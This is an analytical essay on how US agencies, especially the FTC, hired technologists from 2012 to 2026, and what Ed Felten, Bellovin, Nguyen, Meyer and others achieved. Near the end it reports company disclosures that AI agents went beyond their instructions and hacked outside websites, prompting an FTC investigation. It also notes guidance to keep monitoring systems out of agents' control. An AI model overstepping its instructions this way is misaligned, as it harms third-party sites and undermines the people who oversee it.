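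Felten's own career gives Chilson some support. In September 2012, Felten told a working group on web tracking that he had returned to Princeton but would still represent the FTC in the group as a consultant (Felten, 2012). The agency later invited researchers to present their findings at its PrivacyCon event, and nearly 20 took part in the one that AdExchanger's *FTC Relies On Eggheads To Inform Tech Policy* covered. An agency with a few good contacts can evidently learn a lot from outside experts without employing them.

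But staff can hire an expert only once they know they have a technical question. In *Life Amidst the Lawyers*, slides from a talk about his year as Felten's successor, Bellovin (2013) describes a case in which they might not have known. While the FTC was revising its children's online privacy rules, the chairman favoured an approach that was inconsistent with how the web works. Bellovin wrote a memo explaining the problem and an alternative, and the final rule "got it right". This is Bellovin's own account, and a company or an academic might have pointed out the mistake later. But he was able to catch it while the draft was easy to change because he was already in the chairman's office.

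Chilson said that the FTC needed in-house expertise "throughout its bureaus and divisions" to bring better cases, and that a chief technologist could help but was not the only way to get there. He objected to relying on one short-term adviser at the top. Bellovin's experience partly supports his view. Bellovin said that his job was mainly reactive and that he sometimes had to persuade someone else to act. He also spent much of his time with the privacy division, teaching the staff about cryptography and how companies develop software. That is close to what Chilson wanted, except that the FTC was relying on a professor who would be gone in a year.

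## Evidence from federal hiring, 2012 to 2026

In his 2013 keynote, Felten advised technologists at the right point in their careers to consider a sabbatical in government, and to stay at least a year so that they could be productive. According to Book and colleagues, he also said that no career path led from working technologist to senior adviser. A professor, however, could step straight into a senior post, as Felten had. One listener recommended volunteering on election campaigns, saying that about half of the people who work on them become staffers. Felten agreed and added that campaigns now relied so heavily on data that they needed technical help.

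This advice and his later calls for a culture of government service and for experts in the room suggest four tests for the hiring that followed: whether technologists stay long enough to be useful, whether one government job leads to a better one, whether the profession rewards people for going into government, and whether officials include them in decisions. Length of service is fairly easy to find in public records, but influence on decisions is not. The type of job also matters, because an engineer who rebuilds a benefits website may help a great many people without helping a regulator judge a company's claims.

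### The FTC post after Felten

In *I'm Going to Washington*, Bellovin (2012) announced that he would succeed Felten at the FTC and return to academic life in a year, which just met Felten's minimum. Chilson, a later chief technologist, told Marketplace that holders of the post typically stayed slightly less than a year and used the time to draw attention to one issue. His was how to measure the harm people suffer from privacy and security incidents, and he helped organise a workshop on it for legal scholars, economists and technologists. When the post was vacant in 2019, Ashkan Soltani, another former chief technologist, called the vacancy short-sighted because the agency was dealing with technical questions about Facebook. Asked whether the FTC should fill the post, Chilson said that was up to the chairman.

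Stephanie Nguyen stayed much longer. She became acting chief technologist in October 2021, took the post permanently a year later and held it until early 2025. In February 2023 the FTC launched an Office of Technology under her, with its own staff and budget. The agency explained that it could not "rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts". That is close to a direct answer to Chilson's point that staff could hire an expert when they needed one. The office mainly supports investigations of companies, so it belongs on the oversight side of federal hiring. Its link to Felten is institutional, as he was the first to hold Nguyen's post. Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, spoke of "in-house skills" when she announced the office. The 2016 report used similar words, but that does not show that she took the idea from it.

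Nguyen (2024), in *The Great Doing*, put the office's staff at about a dozen. That was several times the number of technologists the FTC had in 2012, but only about one in a hundred of the agency's employees. The staff included a software engineer who had built a private web browser for the iPhone, a journalist who had investigated algorithmic discrimination, and a mathematician who had studied online advertising.

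Nguyen's career also suggests that the path Felten found missing in 2013 had begun to appear. She had designed software and worked at the US Digital Service before she became a senior adviser. Erie Meyer worked for the Ohio attorney general, helped start the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Digital Service, and later became chief technologist at the FTC and then at the CFPB. Laura Edelson, a software engineer turned academic, was chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, went back to her university for a year, and returned to work for the Civil Rights Division. Meyer and Edelson described these jobs in the interview *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). Three successful careers do not show that an established career path exists, and they are weak evidence about whether universities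 or companies reward public service. Edelson's career does suggest that working in government need not end an academic career.

The change of administration in January 2025 tested how much of this would last. Jake Denton replaced Nguyen in February. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025) reported that he had graduated from university in 2021 and had researched technology policy at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff* (2025) reported that the FTC dismissed about a dozen employees soon after his appointment, including staff in the Office of Technology. In October, Meyer said that the FTC still had a team of technologists, some of whom had joined under Biden. By 5 December, the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) listed Ian Mason as acting head of the Office of Technology.

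The office still existed in April 2026, when the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* listed it among the agency's support offices. The budget tables give it no separate line or head count, so its current size is unclear. Gould (2026), the acting inspector general, who audits the agency from within, reported in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* that about 250 employees left in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly twice the average. The hiring that followed suggests that the agency had other priorities. By February 2026 it was bringing in 15 lawyers, 10 paralegals and seven statisticians. Statisticians can help with cases that involve a lot of data, but they cannot necessarily read a company's source code.

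### What the FTC's technologists changed

In January 2025 the FTC published a list of its technology work since June 2021. It included an order that banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. The agency alleged that the chain's system had identified innocent people as shoplifters. Felten favoured this sort of narrow measure in 2024, since it restricted one company's use of the technology and left other uses alone. Other orders required companies to delete algorithms they had trained on improperly obtained data. Without a technologist's help, a lawyer might have asked only for the data to be deleted, overlooking that the company would keep what its software had learned from it.

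The FTC said its in-house experts worked directly with its lawyers, but the list does not show what the experts contributed to any of these orders. Khan also favoured aggressive enforcement against technology companies and might have brought many of the same cases without an Office of Technology.

Meyer described a case at an agency she did not name, where the size of a fine depended partly on how many people had seen a certain web page. The lawyers told her that even the company could not know the number. She opened her browser's developer tools and showed them the code the company used to count its visitors. Another lawyer thought the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, could be solved if Facebook stopped tracking people on its own site. Meyer opened the website of the lawyer's small-town newspaper and found a tracking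 pixel, a piece of code that reports a visitor's activity to another company.

None of these lawyers would have known to call in an outside expert, so the stories support hiring in-house technologists better than a list of successful cases would. However, the stories are Meyer's own recollections, and she had recently co-written a guide that encourages state regulators to work with technologists.

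Gould's report comes closest to an independent check. After an audit of spending on expert witnesses, the FTC's Bureau of Competition increased its use of in-house experts and relied on them in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. Case teams must now justify hiring outside experts. The FTC evidently found that hiring them case by case was expensive, which weakens Chilson's alternative. But Gould did not give the in-house experts' fields, and in competition cases many of them may be economists. She also did not assess whether their work changed any outcome.

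Her list of the FTC's most serious problems covers money, court rulings, scams and the security of the agency's own computers, but not a shortage of people who understand technology. In one of those rulings, in 2021, the Supreme Court took away a power that the FTC had used for decades to recover money for consumers. Technologists can help the agency prove that a company misled people, but they can't restore that power.

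### The AI talent surge

The largest hiring effort that resembles Felten's proposal began with President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. The order created a task force, which launched what the administration called the AI talent surge. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) describes how the surge worked. Deirdre Mulligan was a senior official in OSTP at the time, so this is partly an insider's account.

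The administration let agencies bypass ordinary federal hiring in two ways. Direct-hire authority lets an agency appoint a qualified candidate without the usual competitive ranking, and "excepted service" posts fall outside the standard civil service hiring rules. The government's personnel office also issued guidance on higher pay and on the skills agencies should look for, which included machine learning, testing, the study of how people and technical systems affect each other, and design that protects the public's rights and safety. The guidance was meant to open these jobs to people without conventional academic backgrounds.

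The administration had made more than 200 hires by the end of July 2024. By the end of the year, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had reported more than 250 "AI practitioners" hired, in its summary of that October's conference. Mulligan and Bamberger's account of the hiring cites neither Felten nor the 2016 report. The hiring closely resembles what the report proposed in Recommendations 5 and 6, but there is no evidence here that the report led to it.

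Most of the hiring that Mulligan and Bamberger describe in detail was for using AI, not for overseeing companies that sell it. The Department of Homeland Security hired nearly 50 people to help counter fentanyl networks, combat child sexual exploitation and deliver immigration services. The FTC and the CFPB had technologists working on enforcement and encouraged other agencies to hire them. The total of 250 includes both kinds of work, so it greatly overstates the growth in regulators' expertise.

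The administration also planned a reserve of experts from universities and elsewhere whom agencies could borrow for short projects. The reserve would have let people who cannot leave their jobs for a year work for the government, but it was not running when Biden left office.

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration's job cuts began with probationary employees, who have fewer protections because they are new to their posts. Many people who joined during the talent surge in 2024 would have been in that group.

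According to Meyer, the administration fired and reinstated the CFPB's technologists several times. They were still employed in October 2025, but she understood from court records that they were not allowed to do work such as supervising large technology companies that offer financial services. A staff count would have included these technologists even though their skills were not being used. Meyer was more hopeful about the states, where she believed perhaps 20 attorneys general had some technical staff.

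### DOGE and the US Tech Force

On the day he took office, Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive then associated with Elon Musk. The organisation had been sending engineers to agencies to repair public services, and now it also sent people to find cuts. They reached the FTC in April 2025, according to Axios (2025).

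DOGE is a difficult case for Felten because its engineers had the access to agencies and the backing of people in power that he had often said technologists lacked. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, saw a familiar mistake in DOGE's plan to spread AI across the government. Berkman Klein Center's *DOGE Plan to Push AI Across the US Federal Government* quotes his description of engineers who arrive with "swashbuckling confidence" and believe that technical skill can clear an agency's bottlenecks. He warned of misinterpretations, failures of accountability and harm to the public.

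Felten had praised the Digital Service in similar terms, crediting its work on veterans' claims partly to breaking bureaucratic logjams. He knew that an outsider cannot easily tell a pointless delay from a safeguard. He told his 2013 audience that government is designed to make things hard to do, because its checks and balances exist to prevent abuse. He also said he had needed help from FTC staff who knew how to work with Congress and other decision-makers.

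Felten's method of advising, in which the technologist first learns what officials know and want, would rule out much of what Green criticised. His practical conditions would not, because someone can stay for a year, have a good career and sit in every important meeting without understanding what the agency does. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies that know a field, such as health care, should stay in charge of protecting rights and safety in it, with technical experts helping them. On that view, an engineer at a benefits agency needs to learn how people qualify for benefits before she automates the decision.

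Green's criticism concerns engineers who change how agencies work, so it applies only partly to technologists who advise regulators. Regulators can overrule a bad adviser before a rule takes effect, but someone who controls an agency's computer systems can do damage before anyone reviews the plan. Knowledge of the agency's work therefore matters more for technologists with more direct power.

In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms. The terms are longer than Felten's minimum, and the programme gives young engineers a way into government that did not exist in 2013. But the work is mainly building and modernising government systems. Technology companies also support the programme and can recruit its members afterwards,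 so it may do more to connect government with industry than to give regulators independent advice.

### Felten's removal from the PCLOB

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed Felten and the two other Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. That left one member, too few for the board to act formally. Felten and a colleague, Travis LeBlanc, sued. In May 2025 federal judge Reggie Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful. The law creating the board does not expressly limit the President's power to dismiss members, but Walton inferred a limit from the board's job of overseeing the executive branch. In July an appeals court suspended his ruling while the government appealed.

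Felten's party affiliation is enough to explain why the administration removed him, and nothing suggests that his technical advice was a reason. Still, the board lost a computer scientist with more than six years' experience of its work, which nobody could replace quickly. Advisers who keep their jobs also have a reason to keep quiet if they expect to be fired for unwelcome advice.

Secure tenure also has a drawback, because Felten's question "Who elected you?" applies to an adviser whom an elected government cannot dismiss. The case for tenure depends on the job. A President can reasonably want to choose his own technology advisers, but a board that reviews the government's surveillance needs some protection from that government. The FTC falls somewhere between the two, because its commissioners decide cases against private companies. In February 2026, Gould listed the legal dispute over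 the President's power to remove commissioners among the agency's uncertainties. The FTC replied that its daily operations would not change if the President won.

### Overseeing AI companies in 2026

The Commerce Department's centre for testing AI is the clearest example of a federal office whose technical staff examine the most advanced models. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, set up to test models, research their risks and write guidance for developers. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its agenda. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

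That month the centre and two security agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They advised companies to limit what agents can reach on a network and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' control. Writing this advice takes expertise, but companies are free to ignore it. The centre therefore gives the government knowledge of AI, but not the power to take a company to court, which a regulator such as the FTC has.

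A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October would have given outside experts a larger role. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have assessed advanced models and reported imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then have asked a court to block a model, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. Under such a system, the government would need fewer testers of its own, but it would still need people who could judge an evaluator's report quickly and defend that judgment in court.

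That same month, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its vice chairs are a Defense Department undersecretary, the director of the Office of Personnel Management and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. All four already have demanding jobs, so the quality of the assessment will depend heavily on the staff who write it and whether they can check what AI companies tell them.

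Ferguson's agency, the FTC, faces that problem. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, after companies had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked outside websites. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents and on their safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

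Edelson had explained a year earlier that a technologist is useful at this stage because investigators have to use a company's own technical terms to get the documents they want. They also need someone who can recognise when the company is using jargon to obscure an answer. The Office of Technology exists to give this kind of help, but the FTC would tell the Associated Press only that it was investigating (*FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026), so it is not clear whether the office's technologists are working on the investigation.
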